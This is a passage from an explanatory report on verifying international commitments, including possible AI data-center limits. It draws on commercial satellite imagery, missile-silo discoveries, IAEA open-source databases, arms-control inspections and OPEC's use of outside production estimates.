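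Planet's restrictions also raised doubts about the government's reasons. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies argued that a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the images for targeting. He suspected that officials wanted to avoid further embarrassment after satellite images helped reporters show that the United States had probably struck an Iranian school. The magazine found no evidence that Iran had used images from an American company. Protecting troops was a real reason for the restriction, but the restriction also prevented outsiders from checking the government's claims about the war. In a dispute over an AI commitment, a government could likewise cite security to hide a site that violated it.

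### What the US government can order

American satellite companies need a federal license, and the conditions depend on what their foreign competitors can do. The rules in the eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) divide satellite systems into three tiers:

- Tier 1 systems collect data that is substantially the same as data already available from sources without an American license, such as foreign companies.
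- Tier 2 systems collect data that is otherwise available only from other American license holders.
- Tier 3 systems collect data that nobody else offers.

The secretary of commerce can issue a "limited-operations directive" to companies with Tier 2 or Tier 3 systems if the secretary of defense or the secretary of state decides it is necessary. The directive can temporarily stop them from collecting or distributing images when national security concerns increase, or when international obligations or foreign policy require it. Tier 3 systems may also face extra temporary conditions. Tier 1 systems are exempt from these directives, but all three tiers must follow a special limit on the sharpness of images of Israel.

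As foreign satellites improve, more American systems will probably move into Tier 1, and the government will probably lose much of its power to restrict them. But according to the Columbia Journalism Review, the government has never formally used its power to order companies to withhold images. It asked Planet to act "voluntarily", and in 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp images of the country.

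The government can often get image suppliers to do what it wants because it is an important customer. Planet's defense and intelligence business grew by more than 50 percent last year. Legal limits on directives offer little protection if a company complies with a request it could refuse. A verifier should therefore ask how much of an image supplier's revenue comes from governments, especially any government whose commitment the verifier might be checking.

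Official control could increase. NEWSru.co.il reported that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, particularly companies that regularly sell to the government. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same places. Those images might help Iran's military, but an American official would be unwise to rely on them when accusing a Chinese company of breaking a commitment.

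If a government asks for raw images of its own territory, every license holder must offer those it has collected, without delay and on reasonable terms, unless the law or the holder's license forbids it. A country could use these images for verification, either to enforce a commitment at home or to answer an accusation from abroad. It has no similar right to images of other countries.

### Substitutes for American images

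The main free alternatives are two European Union satellite programs: Sentinel-2, which takes ordinary photographs, and Sentinel-1, whose radar works at night and through cloud. But on July 13, 2026, the EU agreed to a US request, made seven weeks earlier, to delay both programs' images of part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours, according to Geoawesome. Hunterbrook Media had earlier reported apparent limits on Sentinel-2 images of the Red Sea. A one-day delay would not affect a count of data centers, but the agreement shows that the EU may restrict images at another government's request.

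The larger problem is that Sentinel-2's images are too coarse to show cooling equipment. Kelevitch's *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (2026) gives the resolution of several Turkish and Emirati satellites that could provide the missing detail. The table below compares these satellites by how many pixels would span a cooling-tower fan at Google's Omaha site.

| Source | Pixel size | Pixels across a 5.5-meter fan | Controlled by |
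|---|---:|---:|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 0.6 | European Union |
| Göktürk-2 | 2.5 m | 2 | Turkish air force |
| Göktürk-1 | 0.7 m | 8 | Turkey |
| Airbus, sharpest images | about 0.3 m | 18 | European company |
| Foresight (radar) | 0.25 m | 22 | Space42, United Arab Emirates |

Göktürk-1 could probably show large cooling towers, but its images are coarser than the 50-centimeter resolution the Federation of American Scientists recommends for identifying equipment. Radar images from Foresight are sharper but record reflected radio waves instead of color, so an analyst couldn't look for the colored ghost images of moving fans. Airbus is the most practical substitute, and journalists have bought single images from it for a few hundred dollars. But Airbus declined to tell the Columbia Journalism Review how it handled images of the war zone.

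Kelevitch argues that countries buying their own satellites have often traded one dependence for another. For example, the Emirati company Space42 built its Foresight satellites with the Finnish company Iceye, so the satellites partly depend on Finnish export policy. The United Arab Emirates also hosts large data centers. If it were accused of hiding one, a verifier couldn't treat an image from an Emirati satellite as independent evidence.

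Even images from an interested party can be useful if an analyst can check them. The Washington Post collected 128 satellite images of damage at American bases that Iranian media had published, and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images. The Iranian images and older Planet images helped reporters document at least 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. The Iranian images appeared genuine but incomplete, because reporters found ten damaged structures in the Planet images that did not appear in the Iranian set.

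A verifier could treat a company's images of its own data center in the same way. It could check the outline of a new building against Sentinel-2 images and the surroundings against an older commercial image. Neither would show whether the company had edited out a row of chillers installed last month. To check that, the verifier would need a recent, sharp image from another supplier or a visit to the site.

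### China's limits on company records

Trackers need documents as well as images, and in China the documents can be harder to replace. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without approval. Chinese authorities had released all five by March 2025.

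In April 2023, police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. In May, state television showed officers raiding Capvision, which arranges paid conversations between investors and industry experts. A revised counter-espionage law took effect that July. It expanded the definition of spying beyond obtaining state secrets to include obtaining other documents and data related to national security and interests, but it does not clearly define which documents and data qualify. A researcher in China who collects power records for a data center used by the military, or asks an engineer about its chips, could face serious legal risk.

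Around the same time, Wind, a leading Chinese financial data service, stopped giving some foreign customers access to certain company records. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing restricted data partly because American think tanks had used open sources to write about Chinese technology and the military. Research that reveals something important can therefore make later research harder. Governments elsewhere have also pressured the estimators themselves, as Saudi Arabia has done with firms that track its oil output.

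The restrictions haven't closed off China completely. Strider and Epoch AI have both used public Chinese documents to track data centers since then. But a permit that is online today may be gone when an official needs to show it to someone else. A tracker should save each document when it finds it, with the date and web address, and keep a copy outside China. Strider shares its sources only on request, which may help keep them available.

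## What arms control learned from open-source analysts

Private researchers were counting missiles in commercial satellite images years before market trackers began counting data center chillers, and governments have sometimes confirmed or rejected the researchers' results. In 2021, researchers found three fields of missile silos that the Chinese government had not announced. In 2011, a Georgetown University team suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, more than ten times the leading independent estimate. That suggestion was almost certainly wrong. The two cases help show when a verifier can trust this kind of analysis.

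### The search for inflatable domes

The 2021 search built on an earlier discovery. Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, had used a Chinese television clip of a military exercise to locate a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia, as his colleague Matt Korda recounts in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026). Builders there covered each new silo with a shelter while they worked on it. The first shelters looked like large garages, but in early 2021 they began using inflatable domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter.

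Decker Eveleth, then an undergraduate at Reed College, looked for the same domes elsewhere. He worked with Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. In satellite images of the desert near Yumen, in Gansu province, he found about 120 construction sites spread over roughly 700 square miles. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) reported that each site was about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbor. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, linked groups of ten sites to what may have been launch control centers. Some older images, taken before the shelter went up, showed a round hole at the site.

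The images came from Planet, whose satellites photographed the area almost every day with pixels 3 meters across. A higher-resolution image covers only about 30 square miles, so covering the field once would have taken at least 23 of them, and the analysts would first have had to know where to look. A typical dome covers about 4,125 square meters, or some 460 pixels on a Planet image, which is enough to recognize its shape. Frequent images also let the analysts date the construction. They first said it had begun after February 2021, then found that they had overlooked sites from March 2020 and published a correction.

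Lewis and Eveleth thought it would have been impossible to detect and describe the field without Planet's images. This was probably too strong a claim about detection, because Roderick Lee, of a US Air Force research institute, soon found another field on free Sentinel-2 images, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. A dome at that site covers fewer than 50 of Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels. But Lee was searching after Eveleth's discovery, when analysts knew that a grid of domes in the desert was worth a closer look.

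Korda and Kristensen found the second field in July, after Eveleth's success prompted Korda to search for more. The dates and most of the counts below come from *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021).

| Silo field | Disclosed by | Date in 2021 | Silos first reported |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Yumen | Eveleth and Lewis | June 30 | about 120 |
| Hami | Korda and Kristensen | July 26 | about 110 |
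| Ordos | Lee | August 12 | at least 29 |

Korda now puts the total for the three fields at 320. Three separate groups found the fields within about six weeks, mainly because the first group had published exactly what it was looking for.

### Official reactions

Admiral Charles Richard, who led US Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, welcomed the discoveries. "I usually have to pay someone to do that," he told a conference in August 2021, and he encouraged the analysts to keep looking. His command also confirmed that it believed the sites were silos. Arise News reported that Global Times, a Chinese state-owned newspaper, had suggested they might be foundations for wind turbines.

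The analysts tested the turbine explanation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021) describes another Chinese site with a similar but tighter pattern, where sharper images did show wind turbines and no domes. By late 2021, builders had removed more than 40 shelters across the silo sites. At Yumen, the uncovered sites had what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds, with access roads wide enough for missile trucks. At Jilantai, a crew seemed to be loading a missile. The federation still called the silos "suspected" because China had not confirmed them, and it warned readers about confirmation bias. Its images are more useful to a verifier than Strategic Command's endorsement because anyone can check them.

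Strategic Command had probably known about the silos for some time. The political scientists Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg suggest in Good Authority that it may have kept quiet to protect its intelligence sources or to avoid public pressure to confront China. Once private analysts published the finding, officials could confirm it without revealing what American spy satellites can see. An official with secret evidence about a data center could use a tracker's photograph in the same way. But the analysts chose when to publish, so the two governments could not discuss the matter privately first.

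The discovery was excellent monitoring, but no treaty limited how many silos China could build, so there was no commitment to verify. The State Department could only urge China to talk about reducing nuclear risks.

### Full silos and empty ones

The images could not show how many silos would hold missiles. A July 2021 analysis by the federation, reprinted in CounterVortex's *China*, estimated that Chinese intercontinental missiles carried about 185 warheads. If China filled the silos at Yumen and Hami with single-warhead missiles, the number could rise to 415. With three warheads per missile, it could pass 875.

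Lewis leaned strongly toward the view that China was planning a "shell game", in which it would move a small number of missiles among many silos. Eveleth was neutral. The layout at Yumen resembled a plan the United States had considered in the late 1970s, which would have moved 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters.

In the Arms Control Wonk podcast *A Second Silo Field* (2021), Lewis explained why empty silos might be worth building. Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of 226 silos, and each warhead has a 66 percent chance of destroying its target. Each silo's chance of surviving is then 0.34 × 0.34, or about 12 percent. If every silo holds a missile, about 26 missiles survive. If only 22 silos hold missiles, about 2.5 missiles survive, which could carry seven or eight warheads. That might be enough to deter an attack, and the attacker would have to use 452 warheads in either case.

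Kristensen and Korda (2021) were less convinced that the silos were a shell game, because one large field should have been enough for that. Lewis thought the second field made a shell game more likely, since each additional empty silo would use up two more American warheads. Both arguments were reasonable, and more photographs of closed silos would not have settled the dispute.

Asia Times reported in 2026 that China had roughly 100 missiles across its main silo fields, enough to fill about a third of Korda's 320 silos. That is well above the one in ten in Lewis's example, but most of the silos would still be empty. Lewis had also expected China to struggle to build many more than about 400 warheads. A December 2025 Pentagon report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, according to *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026).

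Cameron (2021), in *China's Silos*, recommended that analysts say in advance what evidence would change their minds. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, who also favored the shell-game theory, had done so, naming an increase in China's production of warhead material. Trackers could do the same for unfinished or idle data centers. A tracker that calls a building empty could add that warm cooling units or a new utility connection would lead it to reconsider.

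Open-source totals can be very accurate when a government publishes a lot. In 2010, Kristensen and Robert Norris estimated that the United States had 5,100 warheads, and the government then announced 5,113. This is the federation's own account of one of its successes. The analysts had American budget documents and treaty data, but China publishes far less.

### The tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

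Phillip Karber, a Georgetown professor and former Pentagon official, began studying China's military tunnels with his students after a 2008 earthquake in Sichuan province, the center of the country's nuclear research. Over three years they collected more than 1.4 million words of material, according to The Fiscal Times' *Georgetown Students Expose China's Nuclear Weapons Secrets*. Their sources included satellite images, military journals, blogs, a restricted 400-page manual and two television dramas about China's missile force. In December 2009, Chinese state television reported that the missile force had more than 3,000 miles of tunnels.

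The tunnels were real, and the students had assembled the largest public body of information about them. But the study suggested that China might have as many as 3,000 warheads. In Talk of the Nation's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011), Karber said that Chinese writings recommended spacing missiles about a mile apart in a tunnel. With 3,000 miles of tunnels, he argued, it was fair to ask whether the arsenal was larger than people believed, but he insisted that he did not know the true number.

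This calculation gives the number of missiles that might fit in the tunnels. To estimate how many warheads China could have made, Kristensen, in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, looked at its supply of nuclear material:

| Material | Needed for 3,000 warheads | China's estimated stock | Warheads it could supply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weapon-grade plutonium | 9–12 tons | about 1.8 tons | 450–600 |
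| Highly enriched uranium | 45–75 tons | about 16 tons | 640–1,060 |

Warheads of the type Kristensen considered need both materials, and the plutonium would have run out first, after about 600 had been built. His own estimate was 240, because governments keep some material in reserve and China had few missiles and aircraft to carry warheads. Kristensen also found that the Georgetown team had misread a satellite image. The team had identified buildings near Kunming as a base for large mobile missiles, but the roads and entrances were too narrow for the launchers. He thought the site was probably a munitions depot.

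Karber had also cited an estimate of 2,350 warheads from Chinese websites. In Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), Lewis traced its origin. The websites had copied an essay from a 1995 internet discussion, in which a mathematics professor had summarized a Hong Kong magazine article. Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists went to Hong Kong and found the article. Its figures closely matched those in a 1986 article by an American, Bradley Hahn, including the same 34 percent share for strategic missiles. The estimate therefore probably came from Hahn's 25-year-old article, although it looked like leaked Chinese information.

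Karber replied that his critics were assuming China had stopped making weapons material by 1991 and had never diverted plutonium from civilian reactors. He pointed out that China had kept an underground reactor complex secret for 25 years. These are good reasons to be less certain about the plutonium estimate. But Karber had no evidence for the seven or more extra tons that 3,000 warheads would require.

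China might also have dug the tunnels to protect a small arsenal from attack, as a Carnegie Endowment commentary argued in 2011. In 2012, General Kehler, the head of Strategic Command, said he believed China had "several hundred" warheads (Kristensen, *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal*). Kehler had access to secret intelligence, so his statement strongly supports the lower estimates. China's later growth to about 600 warheads doesn't vindicate Karber, whose estimate for 2011 was five times as high.

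Estimating a country's chips from the planned power of its data centers is like the tunnel estimate, because many of the data centers may be unfinished or half empty. Chip production or sales figures can provide a check similar to Kristensen's plutonium calculation, as they did for Huawei's Horinger campus. If a tracker's sites in one country needed more chips than the world's factories could have supplied, the tracker would have to lower its estimate, even if its photographs were good.

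### The nuclear inspectors' database

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses open sources but does not rely on them alone. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information. The first is what a state reports about its own nuclear program, and the second is what the agency collects itself, mostly through inspections. The third is everything else, including open sources and information that states provide about each other. Analysts compare all three about once a year to judge whether each state has met its obligations.

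The agency stores open-source material in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and twice a day adds new material, including news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts. It tags each item with the relevant country, facility and stage of nuclear fuel production, and AI predicts how useful the item will be. An analyst responsible for that country then confirms or discards the item and corrects any wrong tags. This takes each analyst five minutes to an hour a day.

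Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and proposed a public "OSIS for AI". It would collect corporate disclosures, research papers, patents, news of model releases and shipping information about computing hardware, and tag it all by country, company, model and hardware. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because researchers could build it without permission from governments or AI companies. He rates wider voluntary reporting by AI companies as medium, and mandatory lists of all the hardware in each data center as low because the lists would require an international body with the power to demand them.

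The most feasible tool, a public AI database, would be much less useful without the other two. If IAEA analysts find a news report about an unfamiliar nuclear facility, they can check whether the state has declared it, and the agency can ask questions or seek an inspection. Someone who found an unfamiliar data center in the database would have no declaration to compare it with. The database could still give a future inspectorate several years of records, but it should label articles based on the same press release.

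Krawec also proposes keeping the hardware lists confidential, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. Companies might then disclose more, but outside researchers could not compare the lists with the public database, so the inspectorate would have to do it.

### What treaties say about satellites

Some arms control treaties protect satellite monitoring, but they seem to offer few models for an AI treaty among many countries. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) analyzes an Uppsala University database of 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. The database contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, and seven that forbid concealment, all in treaties between two parties. The analysis came out of a two-day research event and doesn't cover every treaty.

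The ten clauses do not cover private satellites, but a ban on concealment indirectly helps their operators, because a missile launcher left uncovered for American satellites is also visible to Planet's. A government could obey the ban and still press a company to withhold its images, as the United States pressed Planet to do in 2026. An AI treaty could name commercial images as accepted evidence and forbid the parties to restrict images of the data centers it covers.

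A ban on concealment would also need exceptions. The domes over China's silos hid the work from satellites, but they also protected it from sandstorms and winter cold that can crack fresh concrete. Data center operators in hot countries also have practical reasons to put equipment indoors. A treaty could allow covers if the operator told the verifier what was underneath and let someone check.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that inspectors from international organizations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one party to another. Much of this monitoring relies on cameras, seals and sensors that states have agreed to host, so the finding is better evidence for putting meters inside data centers than for watching them by satellite.

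### Inspections without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026, and Russia opposed further visits by inspectors. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposed replacing the visits with satellite images and "cooperative technical means", steps each side takes to help the other see what forces it has.

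The two countries would keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data about their forces and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. They would also set up a body to settle technical disputes. Each side could then choose a silo and ask the other to open its door while a satellite passed overhead. Crews could paint codes on bombers and mobile launchers so that analysts could identify each one from above. Crews could also remove the cover from the front of a missile so that analysts could use satellite images to count the objects inside that might hold warheads.

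Even this much cooperation would leave gaps. Morić and Korda are unsure whether commercial images with 30-centimeter pixels can show if an open silo contains a missile. Government satellites can take images with pixels of 10 centimeters or smaller, but an inflatable decoy might still fool them, and no satellite could tell a real warhead from a fake one. Loading one large Russian missile takes about 12 hours, so a satellite that passed overhead less often than that could miss it. The proposal relies on many checks over several years, which would make a large deception increasingly hard to sustain.

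Some evidence suggests that remote monitoring can detect large violations. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the State Department had "high confidence" that Russia had not greatly exceeded the treaty's limits. But the department could use secret intelligence and years of inspection records. A verifier with only commercial images would have good reason to be less confident.

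Data center operators could cooperate in similar ways. They could leave cooling equipment uncovered, paint a number on each roof, and announce when they planned to install chillers or start a building. If an operator declared a building idle, the verifier could choose the time for a thermal image. These steps would improve estimates of power and construction progress. However, even opening a data center's roof would reveal only rows of servers, unlike opening a silo door, which can reveal the missile that a treaty limits.

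### One use or many

Analysts can often recognize missile silos because countries build them in similar ways, usually far from cities. China used several kinds of shelter within two years, but analysts still recognized the sites from their spacing and surroundings. Data centers are harder to recognize because they vary more and often stand near warehouses and factories. A search like Eveleth's can still work when a company repeats a design, as Epoch AI showed by matching Amazon's buildings in Mississippi to a known site in Indiana.

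The more important difference is what an analyst knows after identifying a site. A silo is for launching missiles, and a treaty can count it as a launcher even when it is empty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Suppose analysts correctly identify 50 large AI data centers, and the operators of two of them are training a forbidden model. If an official accused all 50 operators on this evidence, 96 percent of the accusations would be false.

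A duty to declare large data centers would avoid much of this problem, but the signs analysts look for would still change faster than they do for missile silos, whose technology is nearly 70 years old. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would need to keep revising their procedures.

They also warn that inspectors would be hard to hire. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The pay gap would be a serious problem for a team that had to examine training records, but a team that only had to find undeclared buildings could manage with people who read permits and satellite images. Eveleth did that work before he finished college.

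## What sanctions and oil quotas show about relying on commercial data

Oil producers have given private estimators a formal part in an international agreement, whereas the researchers who found China's missile silos had no role in any treaty. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) limits its members' output to influence prices and coordinates the limits with Russia and other allies in a wider group called OPEC+. To judge whether a country has kept to its quota, OPEC averages the estimates of several outside bodies, which it calls secondary sources.

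Governments enforcing sanctions use some of the same data to follow tankers whose owners are trying to avoid detection. OPEC's members have agreed to be measured, so they argue about who should measure them and what to measure.

### Why OPEC doesn't rely on its members' figures

Mollet and Al Muhanna (2018), in *OPEC Oil Production Data*, explain that quotas give members reasons to misreport in both directions. A country might exaggerate its output to get a larger quota, or understate it to hide that it is pumping too much. Many members sent OPEC no figures at all. From September 2017, Iraq's oil ministry reported 4.36 million barrels a day every month, except for one month when the figure changed by 2,000 barrels. Mollet and Al Muhanna saw strong signs of manipulation.

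OPEC's monthly report prints the figures that members supply next to the secondary sources' average. OPEC (2026) gave these averages for 2025 in its March report:

| Country | Own figure (thousand barrels a day) | Secondary sources | Difference from own figure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Iraq | 3,775 | 4,011 | +6% |
| Nigeria | 1,453 | 1,510 | +4% |
| Saudi Arabia | 9,480 | 9,471 | −0.1% |
| Venezuela | 1,081 | 937 | −13% |
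| Iran | none | 3,263 | – |

Iraq, which was under pressure to cut production, reported less than the outside estimate, while Venezuela, which had no quota to exceed, reported more. These differences fit the incentives, but differing definitions of production may explain part of them. Venezuela, for instance, thins its heaviest crude with imported naphtha, a light oil product, so it can export more liquid than it pumps.

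### Six estimators with one method

The study by Mollet and Al Muhanna came from KAPSARC, a research institute in Riyadh. They interviewed the six secondary sources that OPEC used in 2018: the news and price-reporting firms Platts, Argus and Energy Intelligence, the consultancy IHS Markit, the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and the International Energy Agency (IEA), which represents oil-consuming countries. All six started from the same sum:

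**production = exports + domestic use + oil added to storage**

Exports are the easiest part to estimate, because OPEC members ship almost all their exported oil by tanker. Domestic use is harder. Saudi Arabia burned between 300,000 and 650,000 barrels of crude a day to generate electricity, depending on the season, and published the amount two months late. Iraq burned 100,000 to 200,000 barrels a day and did not publish the amount. The estimators filled the gaps with past trends, news reports, and confidential contacts in ministries and oil companies, who might say only that output was "a bit more than last month".

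Monthly estimates of OPEC's total output in 2016 differed by as much as 1.5 million barrels a day, or between 4 and 5 percent. Mollet and Al Muhanna found nothing in the methods that could explain such large gaps. Differing definitions of crude explain some smaller gaps. OPEC doesn't count condensate, a very light oil that often comes from gas fields. From 2016, the IEA classed the output of two large Nigerian fields as condensate, while Energy Intelligence still counted it as crude.

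Many of the estimators also consulted each other before publishing, and all of them could see most of the others' past figures. Mollet and Al Muhanna describe this as an echo chamber. It limits the value of averaging the estimates, which reduces only the errors that estimators don't share. Suppose each of eight firms is typically wrong by 200,000 barrels a day. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by about 71,000. If half of the variance in their errors comes from shared sources, that rises to 150,000, and adding more firms will hardly help.

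Nobody can check which case is closer to the truth, because no one outside the producing countries knows the true output. Data center forecasts are easier to check, because a company may eventually disclose a site's capacity, as SpaceX did for Colossus 2, and anyone with an old forecast can then work out the error. Regulators don't check the oil estimates. Platts and Argus follow international principles when they report prices, but those principles don't cover their production figures.

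The estimators also put more effort into tracking countries that were in the news. They usually showed Qatar's output as flat and missed occasional drops when fields shut down.

### How OPEC changed its estimators

In March 2022, OPEC's ministers voted to stop using the IEA's figures. According to S&P Global (2022), delegates thought a bias against fossil fuels had tainted the agency's data. They pointed to its advice that companies stop investing in new oil and gas production to limit climate change, and they resented its director's public calls for OPEC+ to pump more. The IEA defended its work as "rigorous and objective" and said it would publish its OPEC+ production figures for free.

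One person familiar with the decision also complained that the IEA revised its numbers often and that they differed too much from other agencies' numbers. Argus Media's *Opec mulls removing IEA as secondary source* (2022) gives the example of a large revision to the IEA's estimates of oil demand. OPEC was using the IEA to measure supply, so a revision to demand was a weak reason to drop it. Differing from other agencies is also weak evidence of error when those agencies share sources and talk to each other.

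OPEC replaced the IEA with two consultancies, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy. S&P Global owned both Platts and IHS Markit by then, so one company supplied two of the seven estimates.

OPEC+ next changed its estimators in February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the White House and began pressing OPEC to lower prices. It dropped Rystad and the EIA, which is part of the US government, and added Kpler, OilX and ESAI. One source told Reuters that the EIA had not been communicating the information OPEC+ needed and that politics played no part (*OPEC+ rolls over oil policy, ditches US government data*, 2025). MEES, an energy newsletter, reported that the decision was unanimous. All eight estimators on the revised list were private, so the list included no government that might want to contradict a member's figures.

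Removing one estimator has little direct effect on an average. In January 2026 the secondary sources put Iraq's output at 4.157 million barrels a day, while IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) put it at 4.34 million. If OPEC had counted the IEA as a ninth estimator, the average would have risen by only 20,000 barrels a day. But Iraq's target was about 4.15 million, so it was complying almost exactly by OPEC's average and exceeding its target by 190,000 barrels a day by the IEA's figure.

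The IEA's estimates were not always higher. For Saudi Arabia, its figure was about 370,000 barrels a day below OPEC's average in December 2025 and about 190,000 above it in January. A simple bias against producers would not easily explain this. The remaining firms may also have learned from the IEA's removal that disagreeing too much is risky, although there is no direct evidence that any of them has changed an estimate for that reason.

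### Saudi Arabia's request

In June 2025, during a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, Saudi Arabia pumped much more oil than usual in case the fighting blocked exports from the Gulf. In July it asked the secondary sources to submit a lower figure for June. Energy Connects' *Saudis Ask OPEC Watchers for Data Change to Meet Quota* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reported that the kingdom wanted them to use "supply to market" instead of production. This measure counts oil sold to customers or used in the country, but not oil put into storage. It was about 400,000 barrels a day lower than production.

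The request was public knowledge within days. The energy ministry announced that it had fully complied with its quota and that it had formally briefed all eight secondary sources, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia reaffirms OPEC+ compliance* (2025). Published figures for June then differed by almost half a million barrels a day:

| Source | Measure | Million barrels a day | Compared with the 9.37 million quota |
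|---|---|---:|---:|
| Saudi energy ministry | Supply to market | 9.35 | −0.02 |
| OPEC's average | Secondary sources | 9.36 | −0.01 |
| Platts | Production | 9.54 | +0.17 |
| Argus | Production | 9.75 | +0.38 |
| Saudi report to OPEC | Production | 9.75 | +0.38 |
| IEA | Production | 9.8 | +0.43 |

S&P Global's *OPEC sees strong demand for its barrels* (2025) describes the Saudi report to OPEC, which included both measures. OPEC's supposedly independent average was therefore nearly 400,000 barrels a day lower than the production Saudi Arabia had admitted.

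At least two of the estimators didn't change what they told their own readers. Argus Media published 9.75 million and put the supply figure in a note under its table. Platts published 9.54 million and explained that much of the extra oil had gone into storage (S&P Global, 2025). The figures the firms sent to OPEC are not public. If Platts and Argus had submitted their published figures, the other six would have had to average about 9.27 million, below even the Saudi ministry's number, to produce OPEC's result. Either some firms gave OPEC a different figure from the one they published, or OPEC made the change itself. EnterpriseAM reported that OPEC used supply to market for both June and July after the ministry's request.

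Reuters, which runs its own survey outside OPEC's group, also raised its estimate of Saudi supply in June by 50,000 barrels a day after seeing what the kingdom had reported, according to The Financial Express. That may have made the survey more accurate, but it also made the survey a less useful check on the kingdom.

Saudi Arabia had a reasonable argument. Quotas are meant to influence prices, and stored oil doesn't add to the supply available to buyers. If the country later sold that oil, the supply-to-market figure would include it then. Over several years, the two measures should give nearly the same total.

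A country could hide a quota violation by switching between production and supply to market as the measure of compliance. Suppose a country with a quota of 9.4 million barrels a day pumps 10 million a day in one month and stores the extra 0.6 million. The next month it pumps 9.4 million and sells 10 million. Either measure, used in both months, would reveal one violation. But if the country could choose supply to market for the first month and production for the second, it would appear to have complied in both. An AI company could try something similar under a limit on computing capacity, by asking trackers to leave out chips in a warehouse and later to leave out installed chips that were idle.

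Saudi Arabia appears to have kept using the new measure. In February 2026, before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, it again raised output as a precaution. Reuters' *OPEC confirms big Saudi oil production hike ahead of Iran war* (2026) reported Saudi supply to market of 10.111 million barrels a day and production of 10.882 million. OPEC's average of the outside estimates was 10.110 million, almost exactly the supply figure that the kingdom provided. The remaining 772,000 barrels a day of production appeared only in a footnote to the kingdom's own figures.

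Six months later, a footnote reported a much larger change in the opposite direction. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC+ Data Deck (September 2026)*, noted that Saudi production had fallen by 1.9 million barrels a day in August to 6.24 million, the lowest monthly average since 1990. Yet the secondary sources' total for countries with quotas rose by 627,000, mostly because of Iraq. This was probably because Saudi Arabia was selling oil from storage, which counts as supply to market. Anyone who read only the averages would have missed one of the biggest changes in the oil market that year.

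Of these two attempts to influence the estimates, changing the definition had a much larger effect. It moved the average by about 400,000 barrels a day in June 2025 and by more than 700,000 in February 2026, without anyone having to falsify a number. Dropping an estimator with an inconvenient figure would typically move the average by tens of thousands. OPEC was still publishing the average in September 2026 (Argus Media, 2026).

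### From estimates to penalties

Countries that exceed their OPEC+ quotas are supposed to make up for the extra oil with deeper cuts later, called compensation cuts. OPEC+ judges who has exceeded a quota by the secondary sources' average, so this penalty is based on mostly commercial estimates. In July 2025 Iraq lowered its output partly because of compensation cuts, according to The Financial Express.

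The penalty works only if the country accepts it. Argus estimated that Kazakhstan produced 1.84 million barrels a day in June 2025, 23 percent above its target of 1.50 million. OPEC's averages were similar, at 1.82 million for the second quarter and 1.86 million for the third. There was little doubt about the violation, but Kazakhstan didn't stop. Delegates told Bloomberg that Saudi Arabia's impatience with countries that exceeded their targets was one reason it pushed OPEC+ to raise output quickly that year, which in effect relaxed the limit for everyone.

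OPEC+ has also tried hiring consultants to settle how much each country could produce, which affects the size of its quota. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) describes a plan under which an American firm would assess most members, and a firm from another country would assess Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions. The plan defined capacity as the average amount of crude that a country could produce within 90 days and sustain for a year, including planned maintenance.

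The consultants put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq said was too low. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan also disputed its result. On November 29, 2026, OPEC+ postponed the decision, with further talks due by the end of March and plans to try again to set targets by June 2027. Iraq has warned that it may leave the group if its quota doesn't rise, and the United Arab Emirates had already left in May.

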